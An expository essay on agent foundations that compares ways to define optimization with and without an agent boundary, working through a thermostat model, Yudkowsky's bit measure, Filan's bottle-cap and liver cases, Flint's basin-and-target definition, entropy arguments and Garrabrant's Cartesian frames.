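# Agent boundaries, and why definitions of optimization do without them

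## Two ideas: a system that reaches a target and an agent that acts

An agent boundary separates an agent from the environment it observes and acts on. Most formal theories of decision-making begin by assuming one. Optimization, as used here, is a broader notion. A system optimizes when it tends to end up in a small set of states from a wide range of starting points, as a marble released anywhere in a bowl ends up at the bottom. An observer can recognise that tendency by watching the marble and bowl together, without first dividing them into agent and environment.

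Researchers in agent foundations, the branch of AI safety research that tries to define "agent", "goal" and "optimization", study how the two notions relate. Its terms are not yet settled. *Defining optimization*, an overview from the research group Dovetail, says that no formal definition of an optimizing system is generally accepted, and that people mostly rely on recognising one when they see it. Dovetail wants a definition because it expects the danger from powerful AI systems to come from their ability to strongly optimize their surroundings.

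### States, dynamics and attractors

A state is a full description, within a given model, of a system at one moment. The configuration space is the set of all states the system could be in, and the dynamics are the rule that determines the next state from the current one.

One example is a heated room with 21 possible temperatures, from 10 to 30 degrees, and a heater that is either on or off, so its configuration space has 42 states. At each step the thermostat first switches the heater on if the temperature is 19 or below, switches it off at 21 or above, and leaves it alone at 20. The temperature then rises one degree if the heater is on and falls one degree if it is off.

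Thermostats have long been used as toy models. *The Theory of Hybrid Automata* (Henzinger, 1996) uses one to introduce systems that mix continuous change with sudden switches. The temperature *x* changes at the rate −0.1*x* with the heater off and 5 − 0.1*x* with it on. If the heater were stuck off, the room would cool towards 0 degrees, and if it were stuck on, the room would warm towards 50, so only the switching keeps it near 20. The 42-state room keeps this feature without the calculus. Each of its states also has exactly one successor, whereas Henzinger's heater may come on at any point between 19 and 18 degrees.

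Here is a run that starts at 10 degrees with the heater off.

| Step | State before | Heater switch | State after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10, off | turns on | 11, on |
| 2 to 9 | 11 to 18, on | stays on | 12 to 19, on |
| 10 | 19, on | stays on | 20, on |
| 11 | 20, on | no change | 21, on |
| 12 | 21, on | turns off | 20, off |
| 13 | 20, off | no change | 19, off |
| 14 | 19, off | turns on | 20, on |

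After step 14 the room is in the same state as after step 10, and it repeats the same four states forever. Those states form an attractor because the dynamics never lead out of the set, a larger set of states leads into it, and no smaller part of it has both properties. The larger set is the basin of attraction. In this room the basin is the entire configuration space, because the temperature reaches 20 degrees within ten steps from any colder or hotter start. The room also recovers from disturbances, so if someone opens a window and the temperature drops to 14, it is back at 20 six steps later.

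A 2020 definition describes an optimizing system as, roughly, one that moves from a broad basin into a small set, called the target set, despite disturbances. One may object that this is too broad because it includes a marble in a bowl, while people care about optimization that is surprising or impressive. Dovetail accepts that simple attractors count and treats agents as a more interesting class within the same family. This reply doesn't explain what an agent has that the marble lacks.

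### Observations in, actions out

Textbooks on artificial intelligence start from the agent. Poole and Mackworth (2023), in *Agents Situated in Environments*, define it as a coupling of perception, reasoning and acting, and they count a heater's thermostat as an example. The thermostat senses the temperature and turns the heater on or off. It has a built-in preference for a pleasant room, though it arguably doesn't know about that preference. For Poole and Mackworth, whether something is purposive is a modelling assumption. For example, a modeller may treat a drug-sniffing dog as purposive but treat a dog in another application as just part of the environment.

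A compact formal version of the picture appears in Beechey, Yuen and colleagues (2026), in *Darwin Mobile Agent*, a framework for training AI agents to operate mobile phones. Their interface is a pair of finite sets, the actions *A* and the observations *O*, each with at least two members. (With a single action there would be nothing to choose, and with a single observation nothing to learn.) A history is an alternating record of what has passed through the interface:

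*h*ₜ = (*o*₀, *a*₀, *o*₁, *a*₁, …, *o*ₜ)

The agent is a function, called a policy, that assigns to each history a probability distribution over actions. The environment is a function that assigns to each history and action a probability distribution over the next observation. After each observation, the policy produces an action, and the environment then produces the next observation.

The heated room fits this scheme if the thermostat and heater together are the agent. The observations are the 21 temperatures, and the actions are "heat" and "do not heat". The environment adds or subtracts a degree. The policy yields "heat" with certainty at 19 or below and "do not heat" with certainty at 21 or above. At 20, the current observation does not determine the action, because the right action is whichever one came before. This is why a policy takes a whole history as its input. As Poole and Mackworth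 point out in *Agents and Environments*, a physical device doesn't have access to its whole history, only to its current input and whatever it has stored, which they call its belief state. The thermostat needs to store only one bit, which records whether the heater is on. That bit also determines the action when a run begins at 20 degrees and there is no earlier action to repeat.

### The outer line and the inner line

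Much confusion on this subject comes from using "boundary" for two different things. The system boundary determines what belongs to the system under study, and the agent boundary divides that system into an agent and its environment.

The word "environment" adds to the confusion because it has two meanings. In systems theory it means whatever lies outside the system, and Open University teaching material describes the boundary as the place where the system ends and the environment begins. Poole and Mackworth call an agent together with its environment a "world", so their environment is inside the outer boundary, not beyond it as in systems theory.

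SEBoK's *System Boundary (glossary)* (2024), part of a reference work for systems engineers, adopts Peter Checkland's definition of a system boundary as a distinction made by an observer. Meadows (2015), in *Thinking in Systems*, argues that no system has a single legitimate boundary and that the right one depends on the question. A boundary can be too narrow, as when planners treat congestion without considering where people settle. They build highways, which attract housing along their length, and the new households fill the highways with cars. A boundary can also be too wide, and Meadows complains of analysts whose diagrams run to several pages and bury the answer. She represents the sources and sinks that a model ignores as clouds. The heated room has at least two, the cold air outside and the heater's fuel.

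The inner line is just as movable. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook on reinforcement learning (the study of how agents learn from reward), warn that it is usually not the physical boundary of a body. A robot's motors and sensors normally belong to the environment, as do a person's muscles and skeleton. Their general rule is that anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily is outside it, so the line marks the limit of the agent's absolute control, not of its knowledge. Their exercise on driving gives four places to draw the line, depending on whether the actions are movements of the pedals and steering wheel, torques at the tires, muscle twitches, or choices of destination. The student has to work out whether there is any fundamental reason to prefer one.

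Researchers also differ on whether reward must come from outside the agent. Sutton and Barto always compute it outside, because reward defines the task and the agent must not be able to change it at will. Beechey and colleagues allow reward to come from inside or outside the agent, and they plan to move the choice of tasks and the checking of results from the environment into the agent.

In the heated room, the control rule puts the temperature outside the agent, because switching the heater once cannot set it to an arbitrary value. The rule does not settle whether the heater is part of the agent. If it is, the agent needs its one bit of memory, as above. If the heater is part of the environment, the thermostat can have three actions, "switch on", "switch off" and "leave alone", and needs no memory. The 42 states, the dynamics and the run in the table are the same either way.

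If someone relabels the 42 states with the numbers 1 to 42 in random order and keeps only the list of which number follows which, the four-state attractor and its basin remain, since neither depended on the difference between a thermostat and a roomful of air. But the agent can no longer be identified, because nothing in the list marks one feature of a state as an observation and another as an action. A target set needs only the system boundary, whereas an agent also needs the agent boundary, which the dynamics alone do not supply. Dovetail's *Optimization*, a glossary page, makes a related distinction between an optimizing system, which is the whole, and an optimizer, a region of the state that may be credited with the optimization. It adds that one can look for an optimizer only if the states have some notion of locality, which a shuffled list of numbers lacks.

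A definition of optimization that does without an agent boundary still needs a system boundary, because the target set depends on what the system includes. Suppose the heater burns gas from a tank, and an analyst widens the system boundary to include the tank. Each state now needs a third entry for the remaining gas. Eventually the tank runs out, and the room goes cold and stays cold. The states near 20 degrees, which were the attractor under the narrower boundary, are now states the system only passes through.

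### Conditional independence

Several attempts to find the inner line, rather than stipulate it, rely on conditional independence, an idea from probability theory. Two things are conditionally independent given a third if, once you know the third, learning about one gives you no further information about the other.

Take two neighbours who each listen to the same weather forecast before leaving home. Rain is in the forecast on half of all days. Each neighbour carries an umbrella with probability 0.9 when the forecast is for rain and 0.1 when it is for a dry day, and neither looks at what the other does. Someone who has not heard the forecast should give even odds that the second neighbour has an umbrella. If that person then sees the first neighbour with one, the probability rises to 0.82, because the umbrella is evidence about the forecast. For someone who has already heard a forecast of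 rain, the probability is 0.9 before seeing the first neighbour and 0.9 afterwards. In symbols, with *F* for the forecast and *X* and *Y* for the two umbrellas,

P(*Y* | *X*, *F*) = P(*Y* | *F*)

The forecast screens off one umbrella from the other. The umbrellas are still correlated when the forecast is not taken into account, so anyone who has not heard it can use one umbrella to predict the other.

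The same relation can hold over time. In a Markov decision process, the model of an environment central to Sutton and Barto's chapter, the present state and action screen off everything earlier from what comes next. Sutton and Barto treat this as a requirement on the state, which must include every aspect of the past that makes a difference to the future. In the heated room, the temperature meets this requirement only in combination with the state of the heater. An observer who walks in long after the start and finds the room at 20 degrees cannot tell whether the next reading will be 19 or 21, but one who also knows that the previous reading was 19 can be sure the next will be 21. A Markov blanket is the corresponding screen between inside and outside, a set of variables that, once known, make the inside of a thing independent of the outside.

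### The embedded agency critique

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a well-known critique of the textbooks' clean interface, contrasts two characters. Alexei plays a video game. He sees only the screen and touches only the controller, and he can hold the whole game in his head. The game is a function from button presses to pixels, and Alexei is not part of it. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She has no fixed input and output channels. She is smaller than her world, so she cannot store an exact model of it. She can reason about and modify herself, and she is made of the same kind of parts as everything around her.

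Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei "dualistic". Their main example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, which considers every computable environment, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI is uncomputable, so it could not be part of any environment it considers. The model still has some value, since Demski and Garrabrant say they feel they understand how Alexei works and want to understand Emmy in the same way.

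Emmy first loses a clear meaning for "what would happen if I did something else?" With an interface, the answer comes from feeding a different action into the environment's function, but without an interface there is no such function. In the heated room's list of 42 transitions, for example, 15 degrees with the heater off leads to 16 degrees with the heater on, and there is no entry for what would have followed had the thermostat left the heater off. To get one, somebody has to draw an agent boundary by splitting the step into a switching part and a heating part, and then replace the switching part by hand.

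The problem is worse for an agent that can reason about its own program. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent may take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. If it can work out that it will take the $10, then taking the $5 has probability zero, and the expected value of taking the $5 is zero divided by zero. An agent that relies on proofs can even end up taking the $5. Suppose it searches for a proof of what each choice would yield, takes the $5 if it finds a proof that the $5 yields more, and otherwise takes the $10. Let *P* be the statement "if the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets $0". If *P* had a proof, the agent would find it and take the $5. The first half of *P* would then be true, and so would the second, because a conditional with a false premise is true. A proof of *P* would therefore make *P* true, and the agent's own logic can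 prove this. Löb's theorem says that if a system can prove that a statement is true if provable, it can prove the statement. So a proof of *P* exists, and an agent that searches long enough finds it and takes the $5.

If two robots run the same source code and have had the same experiences, one robot can treat its decision as determining only its own actions or the actions of both. According to Demski and Garrabrant, which view it should take is contentious in decision theory, and the answer may depend on where one draws the boundary around "yourself".

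## Defining optimization without an agent, 2008 to 2020

Because it is hard to tell where an agent begins and ends, it would help to define optimization without one. The main attempt, from 2020, departs from a measure published in 2008 that starts with someone's preferences.

### Optimization power in bits

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, begins with a prediction people make about each other. If you think someone is highly capable and you know what they want, you expect things to turn out the way they like, even if you have no idea how they will manage it. To turn this into a number, rank all possible outcomes by that person's preferences, count the ones at least as good as what actually happened, and divide by the total. The optimization power, in bits, is

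−log₂ (number of outcomes at least as good as the actual one ÷ number of all outcomes)

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* gives an example in which someone achieves the second-best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight outcomes are at least that good, so this counts as two bits of optimization, and each further bit halves the size of the target. The logarithm keeps the numbers manageable even when the target is very small. Yudkowsky notes that someone shuffling the letters of a book at random would need far more than a trillion attempts to produce a play as good as Shakespeare's.

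The formula needs a preference ordering as well as an outcome. Suppose the heated room is at 21 degrees and all 42 states count equally. For an occupant who likes it as close to 20 as possible, six states are at least as good (19, 20 or 21 degrees, with the heater on or off), so the formula gives log₂(42/6), or about 2.8 bits. For an occupant who likes it as hot as possible, 20 states are at least as good, so it gives about 1.1 bits.

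The formula also needs a baseline, a set of probabilities for what would have happened without optimization. Counting all states equally is one possible baseline. Another is how the room behaves unheated. In mild weather it might be between 19 and 21 degrees 90% of the time, which would reduce the first occupant's 2.8 bits to 0.15. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* suggests reading the baseline as an agent's beliefs about what happens if it does not act, or takes some default action. Under this reading, the definition relies on the agent both for the preferences and for the baseline.

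When the preferences are unknown, an observer can invent some to fit whatever happened. Any particular sequence of 30 coin tosses has a chance of one in 2³⁰, so a mind that wanted exactly that sequence would get credit for 30 bits. To rule this out, Yudkowsky requires that a statement of what a mind wants and how powerful it is shorten the description of later events by more than the statement's own length. A coin that always lands heads fails this test, because "it wants heads" predicts nothing beyond "it always lands heads". Optimization is the better explanation when people can disturb a system enough to lose track of its intermediate steps but can still predict a narrow final result. He accepts that this depends on the observer, since a powerful enough mind could model a human brain as moving parts without needing to mention goals.

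A reader commenting on Yudkowsky's post pointed out a problem with using the bits as evidence that an optimizer is present. The formula gives the chance of a result at least this good if there is no optimizer. But if any optimizer in the area would have achieved at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result is evidence against an optimizer, even though chance alone produces a result that good only once in 1,024 tries.

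### The bottle cap and the liver

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Daniel Filan criticized a family of definitions that included Yudkowsky's. Under these definitions, a system optimizes a quantity to the extent that the quantity is much higher than it would be if the system were absent or acting randomly. Filan wanted a definition that one could check by reading a program's source code. He worried that a trained neural network might be running an optimization process that its makers had not noticed, aimed at something slightly different from what they had rewarded.

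Filan's first counterexample was the cap on a bottle of water. The cap keeps the water from evaporating or spilling, but it is just a rigid object that somebody designed for the purpose. Filan conceded that Yudkowsky's test of description length handles this case, since "a rigid object of a certain shape" is shorter than any description of the cap's goals. He was uncomfortable with this answer because he thought a clumsy optimizer should still count as one even if its source code makes it easy to predict.

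Filan then turned to his liver, which has no such short description. Without it he would die and earn nothing, and given how the rest of his body works, it is hard to think of anything his liver could do that would make him much richer. By the definitions he was criticizing, the liver is therefore optimizing his bank balance. He thought it more accurate to say that the liver breaks down toxins and makes proteins, although that tells you less about exactly what it does. He concluded that a good definition should refer to a system's internal workings. Gradient ascent, for example, counts as optimization because you can see from the algorithm that each step improves the objective a little.

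### Flint's definition

Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) looks instead at the whole system. It defines an optimizing system as one that tends towards a target set from anywhere in a larger basin of attraction, and keeps heading for that set despite perturbations along the way. The embedded agency critique strongly influenced Flint, who hoped that not assuming a split between mind and world would avoid the difficulties it identified.

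If a team of builders is sealed in a chamber with food, beds, power, materials and a blueprint, the contents of the chamber tend towards an arrangement that includes a house. If someone sneaks in at night and removes a wall, the builders put it back the next day. If someone scrambles the atoms in the chamber thoroughly enough, there are no builders left and no house will appear, so some arrangements of the atoms lie outside the basin of attraction.

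Flint also describes a program that computes the square root of two by gradient descent, which means taking repeated steps downhill on a curve, here (*x*² − 2)². The slope at *x* is 4*x*(*x*² − 2), and each step subtracts a small multiple of the slope from the current estimate. With a multiple of 0.05, a first guess of 1 becomes 1.2, then 1.334, 1.393 and 1.410, approaching 1.414. If someone overwrites the estimate with 2 while the program is running, the slope there is 16, so the next estimate is 2 − 0.8 = 1.2, and the program goes through the same numbers again. Most software would crash or give a wrong answer after such interference.

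Flint allows the first guess to be any number, but that range is too broad for this curve. The curve also touches zero at −√2, and a guess of −1 leads there. A guess of exactly 0 never moves, because the slope there is zero. Even in this simple case, one has to work out the basin from the dynamics.

In this example, a configuration is an arrangement of the computer's atoms, not a value of *x*. Flint insists on this because a system consisting only of *x* would be inert, and whatever optimizes it would be outside the system.

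Let *B* be the basin, *T* the target set, and *D* the class of disturbances that the system must withstand. *T* lies inside *B* and is much smaller. The dynamics lead from every state in *B* into *T*, and every disturbance in *D* takes a state in *B* to another state in *B*. A critical review posted under Flint's essay calls the clause about disturbances redundant, because a system that is still in its basin will still reach the target. Without the clause, the definition describes an ordinary attractor from dynamical systems theory, and Flint agrees that his concept is very close to that. But the clause requires an analyst to specify which disturbances count.

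### A ball, a robot and a tree

Flint proposes three ways to compare optimizing systems. Robustness is the variety and size of the disturbances a system can absorb without changing where it is heading. Duality is how far the system can be divided into a part that does the optimizing and a part that it works on. Retargetability is whether a microscopic change can give the system a different target set without making it a worse optimizer.

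A ball in a valley rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the slopes. It still gets there if someone moves or pushes it, but not if someone turns it into a cube. A microscopic change generally won't make it roll to a different place.

If a robot is added whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom, the target set stays the same, but the system can withstand more. A barrier across the slope would stop the ball alone, while a capable robot would lift it over. Flint therefore treats optimization as a matter of degree, with gravity a weaker case than the robot. The robot also makes the system fragile in new ways. A cut wire or a single flipped bit can leave the robot useless, and a different small change to its code could make it carry the ball to the highest point of the valley instead. Flint suggests that changes like the last one may point to something similar to the concept of an agent.

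The robot system is highly dualistic, and it copes well with disturbances to the ball but badly with disturbances to the robot. This difference in robustness can't be used to find the optimizing part of every system, because good engineering removes it. For example, an AI system that keeps working when one of its servers fails is robust to disturbances in the part that does the optimizing.

Flint's example of a system without duality is a tree in a sealed region of soil and air, 100 metres on each side. Only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of atoms in that region contain a fully grown tree, yet the region tends towards one of them from any arrangement that contains a viable tree, even if that tree is only a seed. Moving soil around or stripping leaves doesn't prevent this, and if someone cuts the trunk at its base, the tree will sprout a new one.

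Flint concludes that a tree does not divide into an optimizer and a thing it optimizes. Natural selection explains how such a tree came to exist, but it is not a physical part of the region. DNA is a better candidate for the optimizer, since it stays the same throughout the tree's life. But every cell has a copy, so damage to a few copies hardly matters, and a strand of DNA does nothing without the rest of the cell and the rest of the tree. Flint places the tree between the ball and the robot in retargetability, because changing the shape of its leaves would require changing the DNA in all its cells at once.

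This argument shows that no part *of the tree* does the optimizing. But the system is the whole region, so one could still draw a line between the tree, as the part that optimizes, and the soil and air around it, as the part it works on. This line is awkward because the tree grows by turning soil and air into tree, so atoms keep crossing it, but that is a less decisive obstacle than having no line at all.

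### Flint's answers to Filan

According to Flint, a capped bottle of water is not an optimizing system because its basin is no larger than its target set. Water inside stays inside, but a molecule placed outside does not return. The dynamics determine the basin, so Flint cannot choose it to get this answer. If the cap let molecules in but never out, and the bottle stood in a sealed room, every molecule in the room would eventually enter the bottle through the cap. The basin would then include states with molecules scattered around the room, and the bottle and room together would be an optimizing system.

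In the liver example, Flint takes the system to be the earner together with the whole economy. This system tends towards states in which the earner's bank balance is high, despite a broad range of obstacles, so it is an optimizing system and the liver is a necessary part of it. Flint compares asking whether the liver does the optimizing to asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting. He recommends dissolving the concept of an optimizer and asking only whether the overall system optimizes. He still finds the concept useful for designing intelligent systems, and objects only to treating it as a basic feature of the world.

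Filan replied that a liver clearly does optimize some things, since it performs its tasks reliably and keeps itself stable, but that he was asking whether it optimizes income. Flint's approach drops the distinction between those two claims. It also leaves Filan's original problem unsolved, because knowing that a neural network, its users and the world economy together tend towards some target does little to show whether the network contains an optimization process.

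### Bit counts for the heated room

The heated room meets the definition without reference to anyone's preferences. From any of its 42 states, it reaches one of the six states between 19 and 21 degrees and then stays within those six. The narrowing is log₂(42/6), or about 2.8 bits. This matches the figure for the occupant who likes 20 degrees, but is calculated from the list of transitions alone.

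The 42-state model cannot represent a turn of the dial. The setting of 20 degrees is part of the dynamics, so no disturbance to the state can change the target. To study retargetability, we have to add the dial setting to the configuration space. Eleven possible settings, from 15 to 25 degrees, give 462 states, divided into eleven separate basins of 42 states, each with its own six-state target. Turning the dial moves the room from one basin to another.

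Enlarging the configuration space in other ways can produce nonsense. If we add ten switches to the description of the room, each of which resets to zero at every step, there are 42 × 1,024 = 43,008 states, which all lead to the same six, with every switch at zero. The narrowing is now log₂(43,008/6), or about 12.8 bits, even though the heating is no better than before. By this measure, a program that wipes a megabyte of memory achieves about eight million bits of optimization.

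One could insist on the simplest configuration space that describes the system, but observers may disagree about what is simple. That disagreement would be acceptable if their counts could differ only by a fixed amount. Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given text, has this kind of guarantee, because changing the programming language adds at most a constant. Such a guarantee may be impossible for optimizing systems.

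Infinite configuration spaces raise a more basic problem. *Motivations for the Definition of an Optimisation Space* considers an algorithm that starts from any positive number and ends close to a square root. A tiny interval around the root contains as many numbers as the whole positive line, so by count the target is no smaller than the basin, even though the algorithm has plainly optimized. An analyst can instead assign sizes or probabilities to regions, but then "small" depends on the choice of measure, which is much like the baseline in Yudkowsky's formula. Flint's definition therefore removes the preference ordering more completely than it removes the baseline.

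### Choosing the target set

Six states were a convenient target for the room, but the room's attractor has only four. With those four as the target, the narrowing is 3.4 bits. In the extreme case, one can declare whatever state a system ends up in to be its target. *Defining optimization* lists this among the hard cases and does not treat it as a serious threat, though a good definition should make clear what is wrong with it.

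Flint's requirement of robustness rules out the crudest examples. Billiard balls bouncing around a table eventually stop, but nudging one changes where they stop, so their final arrangement is not a target. A galaxy with a large black hole in the middle may still qualify as a system that optimizes for a larger black hole. Few people would describe it that way, which suggests that people accept a target set partly because it looks like a natural category to them.

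Some goals have no target set. For example, no speed satisfies a traveller who always wants to go faster. Flint noted the same problem with the bank balance, which has no upper limit and so has a gradient instead of a fixed point. The review of *The ground of optimization* recommends a utility function, which assigns every state a number, as more natural for agents than dividing states into good and bad.

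### Entropy

A closed physical system, when described completely, does not show the narrowing that the definition requires. By the second law of thermodynamics, the entropy of an isolated system tends to increase, and entropy is roughly the logarithm of the number of microscopic arrangements the system might be in. When a mushroom grows in a sealed box, the number of possible arrangements increases once the heat it gives off is counted, even though the growth looks like a move towards a small set of states.

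Flint discusses two versions of this worry. In a sealed chamber, the power eventually runs out and the contents decay into a uniform gas, so strictly speaking there are no optimizing systems. He doesn't think this is serious, because physicists and engineers routinely describe steady states without mentioning the heat death of the universe. If necessary, one can assume an external power source or require the tendency to last only until some time *T*. *Defining optimization* similarly allows optimization to be a temporary property of a system's path.

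The other version is that the universe as a whole is heading for maximum entropy and so might count as an optimizing system. Flint answers that almost all possible configurations are already close to maximum entropy. The target set is therefore nearly as large as the basin, so the universe is at best an extremely weak optimizing system.

A metal bar with one hot end shows how much this answer depends on the description. The bar cools to an even temperature from almost any starting pattern of hot and cold. Suppose it holds 100 packets of heat, each in the left or right half, and call the temperature even if each half has between 40 and 60 packets. If a configuration specifies only how many packets are on the left, there are 101 states, 21 of which count as even, so the bar narrows by 2.3 bits and is a modest optimizing system. If a configuration specifies where each packet is, there are 2¹⁰⁰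 states, about 96% of which count as even, so the bar narrows by 0.05 bits and is hardly an optimizing system at all.

Daniel C's *algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization* gives a fuller answer. The microscopic laws of physics are reversible, so two different complete states can never lead to the same later state, and a large basin of states cannot end up in a smaller target. Two states of the 42-state room can lead to the same later state because the 42 states are a coarse summary that ignores the molecules. At 19 degrees, the room goes to 20 degrees with the heater on, whether or not the heater was on before, and the information about whether it was on goes into the molecules.

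Optimization can therefore narrow only part of the world, and Daniel C describes three ways an agent can reduce entropy in one part without reducing the total. It can release waste heat. It can also store the entropy in its memory, as Maxwell's demon does in the thought experiment where it sorts gas molecules with a tiny door and has to record where each one came from. Or it can use information it already has. Suppose the agent's memory contains a copy of an unknown bit in the subsystem it is working on. The two copies together hold one bit of entropy. If the agent uses its own copy to reset the other to zero, the total is still one bit, but all of it is now in the agent. These categories divide the world into an agent, a subsystem and an environment, so tracking where the entropy went again requires a boundary between the agent and what it optimizes.

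Yudkowsky made a related point in 2008. Forcing a switch into the position that saves the world produces at least one bit of entropy, perhaps as a single photon of waste heat, but nobody cares about the photon. Yudkowsky uses preferences to separate what matters from what doesn't, whereas in Flint's account the analyst has to do this by choosing a configuration space that includes the switch and leaves out the photon.

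### Cases that fit badly

A program can also find the square root of two without a starting guess or an estimate that improves over time. It differentiates (*x*² − 2)² symbolically, solves 4*x*(*x*² − 2) = 0, and keeps the positive solution. The problem of finding the *x* that minimizes a function isn't stated in terms of time either, so it would be surprising if the definition of optimization had to include time. Flint found the case fascinating but asked why a dependence on time should be an objection.

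One can defend the definition by pointing to the physical computer. The memory cell for the answer may contain anything at the start and contains √2 at the end, so many starting states lead to few final ones. But this system is not very robust. If someone alters the equation halfway through, the program solves the wrong equation, and if someone overwrites the answer afterwards, it stays wrong. By Flint's standards the program is a weak optimizer, although it gives the exact answer and gradient descent only approaches it.

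The requirement that the basin be larger than the target excludes another plausible case. A very capable AI might have the sole goal of keeping a chess set in a certain position, and give up once anyone disturbs the pieces. It may be very good at fending off intruders, but no state outside the target leads back to the target, so the definition excludes the AI, as it does the bottle cap.

The review under Flint's essay also criticizes the definition as too broad to distinguish the risks from AI. Spreading bacteria, runaway global warming, and an expanding bubble of collapsing vacuum from a particle accelerator would all count as optimization risks, yet they call for very different solutions. The reviewer describes agency as optimization plus learning, meaning that an agent can steer any universe in a class towards an outcome without knowing in advance which one it is in.

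### The choices that remain

Flint says that a satellite in orbit is not an optimizing system, because it stays in its new orbit after a push. Later in the same essay, he uses a satellite in orbit to illustrate a system that loops stably through its target states. The two remarks conflict, but a satellite can be an optimizing system if it is described differently. One description includes the thin upper atmosphere, where drag gradually lowers the satellite from a wide range of starting orbits until it ends up as wreckage on the ground. Another includes thrusters that overcome drag and return the satellite to its assigned orbit after a push. Whether an analyst treats drag or the thrusters as a disturbance depends on whether the target is the assigned orbit or the wreckage.

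The definition avoids an agent boundary because it does not require anyone to say what the satellite observes or which of its movements are actions. But whether the satellite meets the definition still depends on the system boundary, as with the heated room and its gas tank, and on which features make up the configuration space and which events count as disturbances. The physics of the satellite does not determine any of these.

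Dovetail currently defines an optimizing system more abstractly, as one whose trajectory goes up a given ordering of its states. The definition mentions neither a basin nor a target set. In *About this wiki*, Altair presents such statements as Dovetail's opinion. *Order-theoretic optimization* explains that the ordering may look like a preference but may not be anyone's preference. For example, a ball rolling down a hill goes up an ordering in which lower positions rank higher.

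Comparing the strength of two trajectories usually requires more than an ordering of states; a probability measure over them is one option. If the room's states are ranked by how close they are to 20 degrees and all counted equally, warming from 10 to 19 degrees takes the room from 0 to 2.8 bits in nine steps, or about 0.3 bits per step. Dovetail calls this rate "optimization power", by analogy with power in physics, whereas Yudkowsky used the term for the total.

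Once the room is warm, it repeats a cycle of four states. *Order-theoretic optimization* describes an ordering as one in which, of any two different elements, one is greater. The room cannot keep going up such an ordering and return to where it started, so it must go down at least once per cycle. The definition can count the room's steady state as optimization only if it allows ties, so that all four states share the top rank.

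Dovetail also keeps the term "optimizer", which Flint wanted to do without. It introduces robustness and retargetability only for systems that contain an optimizer, whereas Flint applies both measures to a tree, in which he finds no optimizer.

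## Cartesian frames, 2020 to 2021: many ways to divide the world into agent and environment

Flint responded to the embedded agency critique by defining optimization without separating agent from environment. Scott Garrabrant, who co-wrote the critique, kept the separation but treated it as something a modeller adds. Garrabrant's *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* (2020) starts with only a set of possible worlds. A Cartesian frame then describes how an agent and an environment jointly determine which world comes about, and many different frames can share the same worlds.

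*Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021), which presents the theory to philosophers, calls each frame a particular way of carving up the world. Each frame strictly separates agent from environment, but this separation is a feature of the frame, not of the world. In the heated room, for example, one frame groups the heater with the thermostat, and another groups it with the air.

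### Options, environments and worlds

A Cartesian frame over a set of worlds *W* is a triple (*A*, *E*, ·). *A* is the set of the agent's options and *E* is the set of the environment's options. The dot is an evaluation function, which takes one option from each set and returns the resulting world:

· : *A* × *E* → *W*

One can draw a finite frame as a matrix, with a row for each agent option, a column for each environment option, and a world in each cell. Game theorists draw games similarly, with payoffs in the cells. Mathematicians already knew these objects as Chu spaces, and Garrabrant renamed them because he interpreted them in terms of agency. Unlike an everyday boundary, which divides objects, a frame divides possibilities. Garrabrant took up this contrast in later writing.

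An option is broader than an action because it is a complete way for the agent to be. In a frame for chess, each row can be a strategy for the whole game and each cell a whole game. The interface of Beechey and colleagues includes observations and actions from the start, but a frame has neither. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* tries to derive them from the pattern of worlds in the matrix, following the example of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who derives causal diagrams from joint probabilities.

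A frame includes the alternatives that are missing from the heated room's list of transitions. If the room is at 15 degrees and the agent's options are "heat" and "do not heat", the two cells contain 16 and 14 degrees. The theory assumes that both options are open. Rohin Shah points out in an Alignment Newsletter issue on Cartesian frames that, for this reason, we can't apply the frames directly to deterministic physical laws. They describe agency from the inside, once somebody has decided to model part of the world as able to choose.

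### Control and observation

A property of the world is a subset *S* of *W*. "It rains", for instance, is the set of worlds in which it rains. An agent can ensure *S* if at least one row of its matrix lies entirely inside *S*, and it can prevent *S* if at least one row lies entirely outside:

Ensure: there is an *a* in *A* such that *a* · *e* ∈ *S* for every *e* in *E*

Prevent: there is an *a* in *A* such that *a* · *e* ∉ *S* for every *e* in *E*

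The agent controls *S* if it can ensure *S* and can also prevent it. Controllable properties take the place of outputs, so the modeller doesn't have to decide whether a speaker's output is the movement of the mouth or the words, because the speaker may control both.

Observable properties take the place of inputs. An agent observes *S* if it can make its behaviour depend on *S* in any way it likes. More precisely, for any two options *a*₀ and *a*₁, the agent must also have an option *a* that amounts to "if *S*, do *a*₀, and otherwise do *a*₁". For every *e* in *E*,

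if *a* · *e* ∈ *S*, then *a* · *e* = *a*₀ · *e*

if *a* · *e* ∉ *S*, then *a* · *e* = *a*₁ · *e*

*Cartesian Frames*, a set of lecture slides (Garrabrant, 2020), illustrates these definitions with a person choosing whether to carry an umbrella. In the simplest version, the person decides without knowing the weather.

| | Rain | Sun |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Umbrella | umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun |
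| No umbrella | no umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |

The person can ensure seven properties. Two of them are having an umbrella and not having one, and the other five follow from these, such as "there is an umbrella or it is sunny". Only the first two are controllable, because the person can also prevent them. The person can't prevent "there is an umbrella or it is sunny", because it may be sunny even without an umbrella.

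This person observes only the trivial properties, those true in every world or in none. To observe rain, the person would need, among other things, an option to carry the umbrella only when it rains. That option would be a row with "umbrella, rain" in one cell and "no umbrella, sun" in the other, and the matrix has no such row.

If the person knows the weather before deciding, the matrix has four rows.

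| | Rain | Sun |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always umbrella | umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun |
| Never umbrella | no umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |
| Umbrella only in rain | umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |
| Umbrella only in sun | no umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun |

The person now observes whether it rains, because for any two rows there is a row that matches one of them in rain and the other in sun. There are now four controllable properties instead of two. The new ones are "the umbrella suits the weather" and "the umbrella does not suit the weather", which the person controls without controlling the weather.

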